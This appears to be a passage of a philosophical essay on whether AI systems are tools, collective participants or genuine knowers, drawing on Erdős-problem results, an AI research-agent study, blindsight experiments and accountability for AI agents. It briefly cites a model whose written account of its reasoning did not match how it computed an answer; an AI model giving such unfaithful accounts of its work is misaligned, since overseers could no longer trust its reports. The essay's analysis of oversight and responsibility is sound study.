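
### Cultural technologies

Gopnik, Farrell and their co-authors think finding things out is still a job for people. They group large models with writing, print, libraries and internet search as cultural technologies, which let people use what others have discovered. They also compare models to markets. A baker who looks up the price of wheat benefits from what thousands of farmers and traders know about the harvest, without learning it himself. They say a large model likewise compresses a huge amount of text, losing some of the information and letting people rearrange the rest. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect dealing with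 thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

On this view, people supply what such technologies lack, because they perceive and act on a changing world, build theories about it, revise those theories in light of new evidence, and set new goals. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do the same, but in 2025 they thought that existing systems were very far from doing so and that making the models larger wouldn't help. Shalizi (2025), one of the four co-authors, calls language models "a new form of information retrieval". He and Farrell repeated the view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to regard large models as early forms of self-motivated agents.

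The comparison with markets allows for some novelty, since a price can contain information that no single trader has. Farrell and colleagues accept that models may reveal patterns in human writing that no individual could see, so one surprising result wouldn't refute their view. It would be harder to defend if a model produced results that nobody could describe as a summary or rearrangement of what people had written.

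### Children, models and a hot cup of coffee

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) looked for the limits of imitation in an experiment that is now mainly of historical interest. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, they asked 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several language models how to reach a goal without the usual tool. One task was to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, using a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. The pot could hold the cup even though it has nothing to do with coffee, while the lid wouldn't protect your hand. For comparison, the researchers also asked which object went best with the missing tool, and the right answer was the lid.

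Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, give the scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 beside the human ones:

| | Which object goes with the tool? | Which object could replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |

The older GPT-3.5 found the replacement 58.9% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. But Gjerde and colleagues point out that the children were further behind the adults than GPT-4 was behind the children, and nobody concluded from this that children can't innovate.

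In a second line of research, children played with a machine that lit up when they put the right block or combination of blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying things. The researchers then described the children's trials to language models, which struggled to say which blocks mattered. The children had an advantage because they could choose the next trial to settle whatever they were unsure about.

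Gjerde and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 20 new problems and a fourth option, so that a model could not have memorized the answers. They tested adults but no children. In their second study, people scored 88.2%, and GPT-4o scored 86.0% when the researchers told it to evaluate each object before choosing, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o identified a wig as a substitute for a broom, while GPT-3.5 rejected it with the explanation that a wig is not a cleaning tool. Neither model identified a ruler as a way to cut a cucumber, though 80% of people did. With nine options instead of four, people scored 79.1% and GPT-4o 71.0%. All these models are now long out of date.

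The retest removes most of the gap between models and adults, but it doesn't show whether models innovate. Yiu and colleagues propose that if a model can do something, people could probably learn it by imitation, and if it can't, the ability may require contact with the world. That is a sensible way to study what text contains, which was their purpose. But under this rule a model could never demonstrate innovation, because each success would count as evidence that the ability can be learned by imitation. The retest also leaves the question open because the psychologists had set the goal and put a suitable object on the list.

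### Open problems

An unsolved mathematical problem is a better test because there is no complete answer to imitate. Even here, people have mistaken retrieval for discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, corrected the claim. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.

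Within a year, models were solving problems that really were open. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ten more results followed in August from GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released.

Announcements like these are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". They therefore built a test for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he found most interesting and difficult from the 652 Erdős problems still unsolved on his site. Five models had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no human help. A model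 had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that lets a computer check every step.

Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch then tried again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved five in total, after more than $220,000 of computing. Another 172 attempts on the remaining conjectures produced no solutions.

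The test may understate what models can do, because turning a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. According to the results page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the number of solved conjectures had risen to 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a large release by OpenAI earlier that month. This figure includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI, so it isn't a success rate for any model.

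### A conjecture from 1931

One of Astra's five results concerns a question that Erdős raised when he was 18. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has 16 subsets, counting the empty one, and each has a different sum. The same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, although its largest number is smaller. How small can the largest number be? A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, and Erdős conjectured that the largest number N can never fall below some fixed fraction of this:

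N ≥ c × 2ⁿ, for some constant c > 0

Doubling, as in the first set, makes the largest number N equal to 0.5 × 2ⁿ. The second set lowers that fraction of 2ⁿ to 7/16, or about 0.44, and the best construction mathematicians had found lowered it to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be made arbitrarily small.

The argument builds the sets from a sequence of matrices, and in its present form it doesn't show how large a set must be to get below a given fraction. While trying to understand it, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. He and Adamczewski say that people have not yet properly "digested" any of the five proofs. So people could know from the Lean check that the conjecture was false before they understood why.

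Nobody had written this proof before, so it is hard to describe as information retrieval. A defender of Farrell and colleagues could reply that Astra rearranged existing mathematics, and some evidence supports this. Scientific American reports that the key step in another of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". In other cases the method itself has been useful. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and related techniques solved other important problems within days.

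But human mathematicians also combine earlier ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, and that experts can take a long time to decide how much of a solution is new. If rearranging what others wrote includes proving any theorem that follows from it, then most human proofs are rearrangements too, and the description doesn't distinguish the model from a mathematician.

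The view is more convincing outside mathematics. Gopnik contrasts passing on what people have found with testing ideas against the world, as the children did with the blocks. A proof requires no measurements or experiments, so success with Erdős problems is weak evidence that a model could discover what causes a disease.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dividing 372 by 4,000 does not give a success rate, because one family can contain several results or several proofs of the same result, and OpenAI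 published only what it considered significant.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists, among the claimed results, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings. OpenAI also did not publish the prompts, which makes it harder to tell how much help the model had.

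Checking began at once and is far from complete. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but the true share with errors could be much higher, since few people can have read many of the papers in one day.

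SiliconANGLE (2026) explains in a report on the August results that Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that produced it. A mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. The statement may not match if the problem's wording is ambiguous. Part of Erdős problem 741, for example, depends on the word "density", which has several technical meanings. An earlier AI system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and it is still open under a third.

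A correct proof may also be of little use to anyone. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

### Who had the idea?

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show where its ideas came from. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The model worked for about 88 hours, according to Mint. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

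A research group has raised a similar objection to an enzyme discovery made with an AI model, saying it had shared its findings with the model. The case would have been useful because enzymes are physical, and deduction cannot replace observing them. But if the group had already found the essential facts, the model may have done little more than repeat them. Settling such a dispute would require comparing everything the model received with what it produced and identifying the new step. Without a record of both, neither side of the debate over whether AI systems are tools can use the case as evidence.

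OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the arguments for the August results in mathematics, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. OpenAI adds that putting a human author's name on a proof that came entirely from a machine would be dishonest. This is a company's account of its own product, but it describes who did what more precisely than most announcements do.

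### Research without a fixed target

A proof either settles a conjecture or doesn't, but in most research people also have to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on this harder kind of work. They gave the agents the research questions from two unpublished papers by human researchers, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would for the conference.

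The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Kirgis and colleagues attributed the failure to poor judgment. The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors', then dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats to their claims and continued in the same direction. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

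The agents did find a little that was new. One found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, which the reviewers called potentially interesting. The agents also dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented any results.

The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, so the software around the first model was probably not the cause. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

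### Does choosing the problem still separate people from machines?

People and machines divided the work differently in each case:

| Case | Chose the problem | Found the solution | Checked it | Judged its importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New uses for objects | Psychologists | People and models, from a short list | Psychologists | Psychologists |
| Astra's five Erdős results | Erdős and other mathematicians, then Bloom | Astra | Lean, using statements that people had reviewed | Bloom, before there was a solution |
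| OpenAI's October manuscripts | OpenAI, which posed about 4,000 problems | The unreleased model | Lean, for about 42% of main results | OpenAI, when it selected what to publish; mathematicians are still deciding |
| The two AI research papers | The original authors | Nobody; agents ran the experiments | AI reviewers and the original authors | The original authors |

Machines can now clearly find solutions, but people still choose the problems. Montemayor would expect this, since he thinks choosing problems is better evidence of intelligence than solving them. Adamczewski and Bloom say their own test measures a system's ability to solve problems, "not to find them", and add that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. They would call a system that settled all 68 conjectures "an extraordinarily useful tool".

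Choosing the right question also has practical value. Zvi remarks in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only barrier to a result is that nobody has asked a model for it. He quotes a report that two other models proved one of Astra's ten results after the announcement. If the report is right, existing systems could have proved that result earlier if someone had asked.

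A person can know the answer to a problem that someone else chose. Doctoral students, for example, often get their problems from a supervisor and still make discoveries. If a mathematician had disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture in 1990, nobody would have described her as an instrument that helped Erdős to know. On the credit theory, her ability would explain the success, no matter who had thought of the question.

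Montemayor could reply that the mathematician took up the question because it mattered to her and could have left it for a better one. Astra received 68 conjectures and worked on each until it had a proof or had used up its budget. This is a real difference, and it concerns motives rather than mathematical ability.

Solving a hard problem also involves choosing smaller ones. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". (A lemma is an intermediate result used to prove a theorem.) A model that works for 15 hours without help has to decide which intermediate claims to try and which to abandon. Astra disproved one conjecture six times using three distinct arguments, so it wasn't following a single path laid out for it. The goal of all these choices still came from outside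 the model.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had more freedom but used it badly. They could think of promising questions, but they couldn't tell when to persist with one. Montemayor expects an intelligent being to change its priorities as it learns, and these agents mostly didn't. However, this was a weakness of particular models in mid-2026. The next model might have the skill, so it would be risky to base a claim about what machines are on its absence.

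A direct test would give an AI system and human mathematicians the same fixed budget and field of mathematics, and ask them to choose their own questions. Experts who didn't know who had chosen each question would then judge how interesting the questions were. If the system did as well as the people, an observer could no longer tell them apart by their choice of problems. Montemayor could reply that the system was merely extensionally equivalent, since it chose good questions without needing any of the answers. His argument would then rest entirely on the system's lack of need, and the choice of problems would only have been a sign of it.

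### A scientist without goals

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed building "Scientist AI", a system that would make discoveries. They want it to have no goals because they consider highly capable agents dangerous. The system would have two main parts, one that generates theories to explain observations and one that uses these theories to answer questions. Both would work with probabilities, so that the system could express its uncertainty.

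If an AI system with no motives of its own worked out the cause of an unexplained fever, it would discover something that no person had known. Montemayor would still have to call it a tool, however much it discovered, because it lacked motives. A reliabilist could say that it knew the cause, provided that it had beliefs and formed them reliably.

Whether a scientist can do without goals depends partly on who chooses the experiments. Some of this is a matter of calculation. Statisticians measure uncertainty in bits, and they can work out how much of it an experiment should remove:

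expected gain = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after

Suppose a fever is equally likely to come from a virus or bacteria, so the uncertainty about its cause is 1 bit. A blood test that is right 90% of the time for either cause would leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so its expected information gain is about 0.53 bits. If both infections produce the same temperatures, taking the patient's temperature again has an expected gain of 0. A program can therefore recommend the blood test by comparing expected gains, without caring about the patient.

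The calculation works only after someone has decided that the cause of the fever is worth knowing, because counting the grains of sand on a beach would also remove a great deal of uncertainty. If people make that decision, the Scientist AI does not need goals, but it depends on those people for direction. If developers let it choose topics by some standard of interest and keep pursuing them, or if a user put it in a loop with tools and told it to act on its answers, it would begin to count as an agent on the more permissive accounts.

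### Could the agent be a group?

Montemayor also suggests that AI may be best understood as a collective kind of agency, resembling large-scale human cooperation in banks, governments and scientific agencies. Farrell and colleagues also compare models to markets and bureaucracies, but they think it is a mistake to treat such systems as agents. In their view, people talk about markets and states as if they were agents because large systems are hard to think about in any other way, and we do the same with chatbots.

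The idea fits the mathematical results fairly well. Erdős asked the question in 1931, generations of mathematicians developed the methods, Astra found the argument, a computer checked it and Bloom worked out what it meant. None of them did everything we expect of someone who makes a discovery. We already speak this way about large physics experiments, where hundreds of people sign a paper none of them could have written alone. Such a group also has needs and motives, because its human members do, so the fourth premise of the tool argument would not count against it.

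This leaves open what Astra is. A physics collaboration needs researchers, detectors and electricity, so a participant must do more than make an indispensable contribution to count as a member. One plausible requirement is that it can object to the plan and give the others a reason to change it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had the chance to do this when their reviews came back, but they kept to the plan.

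If the collective view is right, and only groups of people and machines together can know a theorem, then the mathematical community doesn't yet know the theorems in those October manuscripts that no expert can follow, even where Lean has accepted every step. Similarly, a hospital doesn't know about a patient's allergy merely because there is an unread note about it in a drawer.

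## Consciousness, trust and moral standing

A hospital presumably has no experiences, so anyone who thinks it can know about an allergy already accepts a knower that isn't conscious. Montemayor thinks a single machine could be such a knower too. He is concerned with phenomenal consciousness, meaning subjective experience, such as what it is like to be in pain. He bases intelligence on attention because he thinks attention can function without experience.

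### Why attention and not experience

His main reason is that the credit theory bases knowledge on abilities, and a feeling is not an ability. In Montemayor's example, a baseball player may be strongly convinced that he can hit a home run, but the conviction doesn't give him the skill. Similarly, a student may feel certain that a conclusion follows when it doesn't.

Montemayor also uses Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. Information is access conscious if a person can readily use it to think, act and speak. A doctor writing a prescription needs access to the fact that her patient has a fever, but it is less obvious that knowing this must feel like anything to her. Montemayor regards access consciousness as a well-integrated form of attention and thinks a machine could have it.

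Attention and experience also seem to work differently. Someone who looks for a blue pen and then for a red one completes two searches, but she sees the desk throughout. Montemayor argues that attention performs tasks that come to an end, while experience has no such stopping point. He thinks basic attention evolved first, because animals needed to select places, colours and movements to survive.

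This makes it plausible that attention and experience are different things, but they could still always occur together. Montemayor needs experiments to show that attention can occur without experience.

### Attending to what you cannot see

He cites the psychologist Robert Kentridge's research on blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often guess correctly what is there. In 1999 Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Lawrence Weiskrantz published experiments with a patient known as GY. A cue indicated where in his blind area a target would probably appear. The cue was sometimes in the part of the field he could see and sometimes in the blind area.

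GY detected targets better at the place the cue indicated, although he didn't see them. A cue in the blind area could also direct his attention somewhere other than where it appeared, whether or not he had any feeling that there had been a cue. A flash may capture attention at its own location by reflex, but GY had to use what he had learned about the cues to attend somewhere else. This is closer to the guided attention in Montemayor's theory.

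In 2006 Yi Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect in people with normal sight. They showed rapidly changing patterns to one eye, which stopped people from noticing pictures shown to the other. The unnoticed pictures were a photograph of a naked man or woman on one side and a scrambled version on the other. A small striped patch then appeared briefly on one side, and participants had to say which way it tilted.

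Participants couldn't tell where the intact photograph had been, but it still affected their accuracy. Heterosexual men did better when the patch appeared where an unseen picture of a naked woman had been, and heterosexual women did better when it appeared where an unseen picture of a naked man had been. Gay men's results resembled those of heterosexual women. The pictures apparently attracted attention according to what interested the viewer, which suggests that even unconscious selection can depend on a person's motives.

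Some philosophers doubt that blindsight is unconscious. They suggest that patients have very poor conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing. This explanation works less well for Jiang's participants, who could not locate the pictures even when they had to guess.

Another limitation, which matters more for machines, is that Jiang's participants and GY were awake, understood their instructions and were conscious of many other things. The results show that a conscious person can attend to something without being conscious of it, but not that a being with no experience at all could attend to anything.

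### Views that require experience

Several philosophers deny that attention can occur without consciousness, even in this limited way. Jesse Prinz holds that a perception becomes conscious when attention makes it available to working memory, the short-term store people use for reasoning. On his view, a process simpler than attention selected GY's targets. Declan Smithies similarly argues that attention makes information fully available for the rational control of thought and action. Blindsight patients can't use information about unseen objects in this way, since they usually have to be told to guess.

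The disagreement is partly about the word "attention". Montemayor could use another word for what GY did, and the experiments would still show that people can select relevant information without awareness. But he also claims that attention makes an agent responsible for her conclusions. It isn't obvious that GY deserves credit for a correct guess about a target he thinks he never saw.

Smithies objects more directly that only conscious experience can justify beliefs about what we perceive. When you see rain, your experience gives you a reason to believe that it is raining. Block imagined a "superblindsight" patient who has learned to prompt his own guesses, so that correct beliefs occur to him about objects he does not consciously see. Smithies holds that these beliefs lack justification, however reliable they are. The patient resembles Mr Truetemp, and a machine without experience would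 be in the same position.

This explains why Truetemp's beliefs seem blind, but it makes stored knowledge harder to explain. A sleeping doctor still knows what causes meningitis, although she isn't experiencing anything related to it. Smithies answers that her stored beliefs dispose her to make conscious judgments. Montemayor doesn't need this step, because he requires only that the knowledge be part of abilities she can use. He also holds that a standard for rationality must be one that people actually meet, and people draw many good inferences without noticing them.

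Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, rejects the assumption that general intelligence doesn't need feelings. He finds this assumption in Tik-Tok, the mechanical man in Frank Baum's Oz stories, who can think, speak and act but cannot feel. Kyambadde argues that qualitative states, such as moods, sensations and pleasure, give a mind's internal processing a meaning that comes from the world rather than from a programmer. He argues that they also allow an agent to control its actions in a way that earns it credit.

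He thinks engineers could reproduce both functions in a machine. For the control of action, he borrows the idea of an internal model from control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves. He allows that experiences like ours may depend on brain chemistry, so such a machine might not have them, but it would have states that served similar functions. His position is closer to Montemayor's than it first appears, because both think current designs lack something that makes success the agent's own, and both allow that a machine could acquire it.

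### A knower that could not be good

Montemayor allows a machine to know things without feeling, but he does not think it could be a full moral agent, able to act rightly or wrongly and answer for what it does. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A full moral agent responds to other people's needs because she cares about them.
2. To care in this way, she must be able to feel empathy.
3. Such feelings depend on the needs of a living body.
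4. A machine has no such body, so it can only simulate the feelings.

He distinguishes working out what someone feels from sharing the feeling and from being concerned for that person. He thinks a machine might be excellent at the first and incapable of the other two. Such a machine could be dangerous because it could learn exactly what moves people without caring what happens to them.

One of Montemayor's examples is Huckleberry Finn, who believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery but helps him anyway. The example is effective against the idea that a list of rules is enough for morality, because Huck would have done the wrong thing if he had followed his stated beliefs. But Montemayor says Huck acts well because Jim's dignity is salient to him, and attention picks out what is salient. If so, a machine that attended to Jim's dignity might help him for the same reason. Montemayor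 would have to show that Huck's feelings contributed something that attention could not.

Another of Montemayor's examples is harder to reconcile with his view. People with congenital insensitivity to pain never feel pain, and he says they can't empathize with it, though they learn to infer how to respond when others are hurt. Yet we would hold such a person responsible for deliberately breaking somebody's arm. Montemayor can reply that this person has other feelings, such as grief and fear, which a machine would lack. That is a fair reply, but it means that someone can be morally responsible for an injury without being able to share the victim's particular feeling.

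The third step has the weakest support. The experiments on attention suggest that an attentive machine wouldn't automatically be conscious, but they can't show that no machine could be. Montemayor adds that emotions are closely connected with metabolism and old parts of the brain. Every being known to have emotions is alive, so we can't observe whether emotions require life or only arose that way on Earth. Montemayor allows that genetic manipulation might one day reproduce aspects of moral intelligence, although he would call the result a new form of life.

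His practical advice depends less on this step. He thinks people should keep AI systems out of situations that demand moral competence, which is sensible as long as nobody can verify that the systems have it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) raises a related objection to an argument for fully autonomous weapons that would reliably obey the laws of war, because the argument includes no account of whose laws these would be or how anyone would check the weapons' reliability.

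### Who deserves moral concern?

A being can deserve moral concern without being a moral agent. Newborn babies and cats aren't morally responsible for what they do, but it is wrong to hurt a baby, and a cat's owner has a duty not to starve it. So even if Montemayor is right that machines can't be full moral agents, it doesn't follow that people could treat them however they liked.

He reaches that further conclusion only by assuming that moral standing requires feelings. The assumption is plausible because suffering is bad for whoever feels it, while dropping a thermometer isn't bad for the thermometer. It also explains why we have no moral duties to a fern, even though drought is bad for it.

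But Montemayor's theory makes the assumption harder to defend. By his definition, a machine that was a genuine knower would have cognitive needs, and preventing it from meeting them would apparently be bad for it. He also writes that autonomous agents have intrinsic value because of the skills they use to satisfy their needs. He would therefore have to explain how a machine could have intrinsic value and still deserve no concern for its own sake.

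Because current chatbots learned from human writing, a chatbot's claim to be in pain is much weaker evidence of pain than the same claim from a person, though that doesn't mean the claim is false.

### Relying on a device and trusting someone

The philosopher Annette Baier pointed out that when something we merely rely on fails, we are disappointed, but when someone we trust fails us, we may feel betrayed. A patient whose thermometer breaks buys another one, but she has reason to resent a doctor who didn't bother to examine her.

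Montemayor argues that trust depends on a person's reliability and on a connection between her motives and her success. Because a doctor wants her patient to recover, she may notice a stiff neck that the patient never mentioned. He therefore thinks that trust, unlike reliance on a refrigerator, can extend to unforeseen problems.

A chatbot doesn't fit either description well. It has no fixed job, and it may ask about a stiff neck without being told to, so the range of its abilities is no longer a good reason to classify it with the refrigerator. Montemayor would have to base the distinction on motives alone.

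However, people often trust strangers without knowing their motives. A passenger boards a plane because pilots need licences and airlines check their work. She might be just as safe with a pilot who cared only about his salary. It can be reasonable to rely on a machine for similar reasons, provided that somebody tests and corrects it. But when something happens that no test or rule anticipated, a person who cares about the passengers has a reason to do more than the job requires.

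### Is "tool" the right word?

*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute essay, begins with the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan identifies three ways of describing AI: as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool. She rejects the competitor description because it takes agency away from people and gives it to machines, or in reality to whoever designs and controls them. She objects to the collaborator description because it treats people and machines as equals.

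She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own actions and reflects on them, and that machines currently can't do this. She adds that the words people choose for AI affect how they design, regulate and teach about it. Calling AI a tool keeps the focus on human purposes, although she warns that people can become too dependent on a tool and on the logic built into it.

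The bad effects of calling AI a collaborator may be a good reason to design systems that remain tools, but they are not evidence that existing systems are tools. Her case for that claim depends on what machines can do, and AI agents that plan their work and correct mistakes have at least some of the abilities on her list. A defender would have to explain why these abilities count only as imitations.

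In *Just a metatool?*, Dron thinks the word "tool" misleads in the other direction, by hiding how much the system does. He defines a tool as something an intelligent agent uses to do something to something else. A sponge is a tool because the person does the washing, but a dishwasher is an appliance because it organizes the washing itself. Generative AI does more than a dishwasher, since it also chooses how to do the work and uses tools such as programming languages and web crawlers. Dron calls it a "metatool" and says the user's real tool is the prompt.

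Dron compares this with shepherding. A shepherd's tools are commands and treats, while the dog does work the shepherd couldn't do. But a dog has wants of its own, whereas Dron thinks generative AI acts on its users' intentions. He therefore agrees with Montemayor about motives and disagrees mainly about the word.

Downes (2025) doubts Dron's definition, because pen and paper together seem to be a tool, but accepts that machines have cognitive capacities. The definition is narrow. If a tool is anything people use for their own purposes, dishwashers and chatbots can both be tools. But Dron's main point still holds, because the word "tool" makes users overestimate their own contribution. Someone who asks a chatbot about his mother's fever may feel he has worked out the diagnosis with its help, when he has only described the symptoms. He may also expect the same answer every time, as he would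 from a thermometer.

It can also be unclear whose tool a system is. Dron complains that Amazon's search is designed more to show customers what Amazon wants to sell than to find what they want, so he says it is Amazon's tool, if it is anyone's.

### Trustworthy agents without beliefs

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google researchers, defines an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals related to knowledge without sustained human input and whose actions change what information other people and systems receive. The proposal leaves open whether such a system is an agent in the philosophical sense. An AI agent that searches medical studies every night and updates a hospital's guidelines would qualify whether or not it had any beliefs.

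They want such agents to have three properties:

- Competence: the agent does well in expert tests, keeps its information up to date and can distinguish an established fact from an inference or a guess.
- Falsifiability: it gives its evidence and reasoning in a form that others can check, including the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
- Virtuous behaviour: it is truthful, admits the limits of its knowledge and revises its conclusions in response to evidence.

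The model that added 36 and 59 by one method and described another shows why a model's accounts of its own reasoning need to be falsifiable. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may be a plausible story produced after the fact. They hope researchers will learn to check such accounts against the network's internal calculations, but they don't assume the methods will work on the largest models.

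They also define virtue by behaviour, so an agent that reliably acted honestly would count as honest whatever was going on inside it. Montemayor would call such an agent reliable but not fully trustworthy. Marchal and colleagues come close to his view when they say that current systems don't seek the truth for its own sake. A model may check that a citation exists, they say, only because training rewarded accurate citations. They propose rewarding curiosity and verification more directly. The dispute about goals applies here too, because such rewards might create a motive or only a more thorough habit.

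The behavioural standard is more useful to ordinary users because outsiders can test it. A hospital can count how often a system admits uncertainty when it should, but has no comparable way to measure whether the system cares.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose a nurse asks an AI agent to keep a patient's treatment up to date. The agent reads his temperature, finds an obsolete guideline and cancels his antibiotics. He becomes seriously ill. The description people choose affects where they look for someone to blame:

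| Description of the system | Who answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer | The nurse may have had no way to notice the mistake |
| Metatool | The same people, with less blame for the nurse because the system did more of the work | No designer chose the step that went wrong |
| Epistemic AI agent | Its owner and whoever authorized its action | A record of who gave permission doesn't settle who was careless |
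| Genuine knower without feelings | The machine for its bad reasoning, and people for the harm | Blaming the machine's reasoning does nothing for the patient |

Describing AI as a tool stops people from escaping responsibility by blaming the machine, but it risks placing that responsibility on the nearest user. We blame a carpenter for a bad cut because he controls the saw, whereas the nurse, who never saw the guideline, lacked that kind of control. Dron's description makes this difference easier to see, because a shepherd is responsible for his dog but would still have a complaint against a breeder who sold him a dangerous one.

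*When the Machine Starts to Act* warns that systems that can act may spread responsibility over many people and programs. It recommends ways to trace how an action arose, ways to interrupt or correct it, and limits on what people may delegate. In the hospital, this could mean a record of the guideline the agent used, an hour's delay before any cancellation takes effect, and a rule that the agent may never stop certain drugs.

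Marchal and colleagues would add secure digital credentials that identify the agent's owner, model and permissions. Agents would also log their exchanges with one another, and developers would publicly retract outputs that proved false. With these records, the hospital could find out whether the agent had exceeded its permissions or an administrator had given it too many. The records don't resolve every question of fault, and Marchal and colleagues note that such detailed tracking could also threaten privacy.

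On Montemayor's account, a machine that was a genuine knower would be responsible for reasoning badly, as a careless student is. But it would not be a full moral agent, so we couldn't morally blame it for the patient's illness. Moral responsibility would stay with the people who built, chose and supervised it, even though they would have less control over it than over current systems. This is a good reason to decide who will be accountable for such a machine before anyone uses it.

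### Control and autonomy

The same tension produces Montemayor's dilemma about control, which is that a system cannot be both autonomous and fully under control. An obvious response is that autonomy comes in degrees. Montemayor discusses a scheme by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen that places machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations. An autopilot scores high on autonomy because it can fly with little supervision, but low on ethical sensitivity. It keeps the flight comfortable because engineers designed it to, while a human pilot can adjust her flying for a sick passenger and knows that his needs matter more than another passenger's wish for excitement.

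Montemayor replies that this is only mechanical autonomy. An autopilot that flies for ten hours without help has no more goals of its own than one that flies for ten minutes. Marchal and colleagues give a similar case, in which a person gives an AI "influencer" a worldview that it then promotes in thousands of conversations without further oversight. The system works very independently, but someone else chose its aim. More independence of this kind can reduce people's control without making the system more autonomous in Montemayor's sense.

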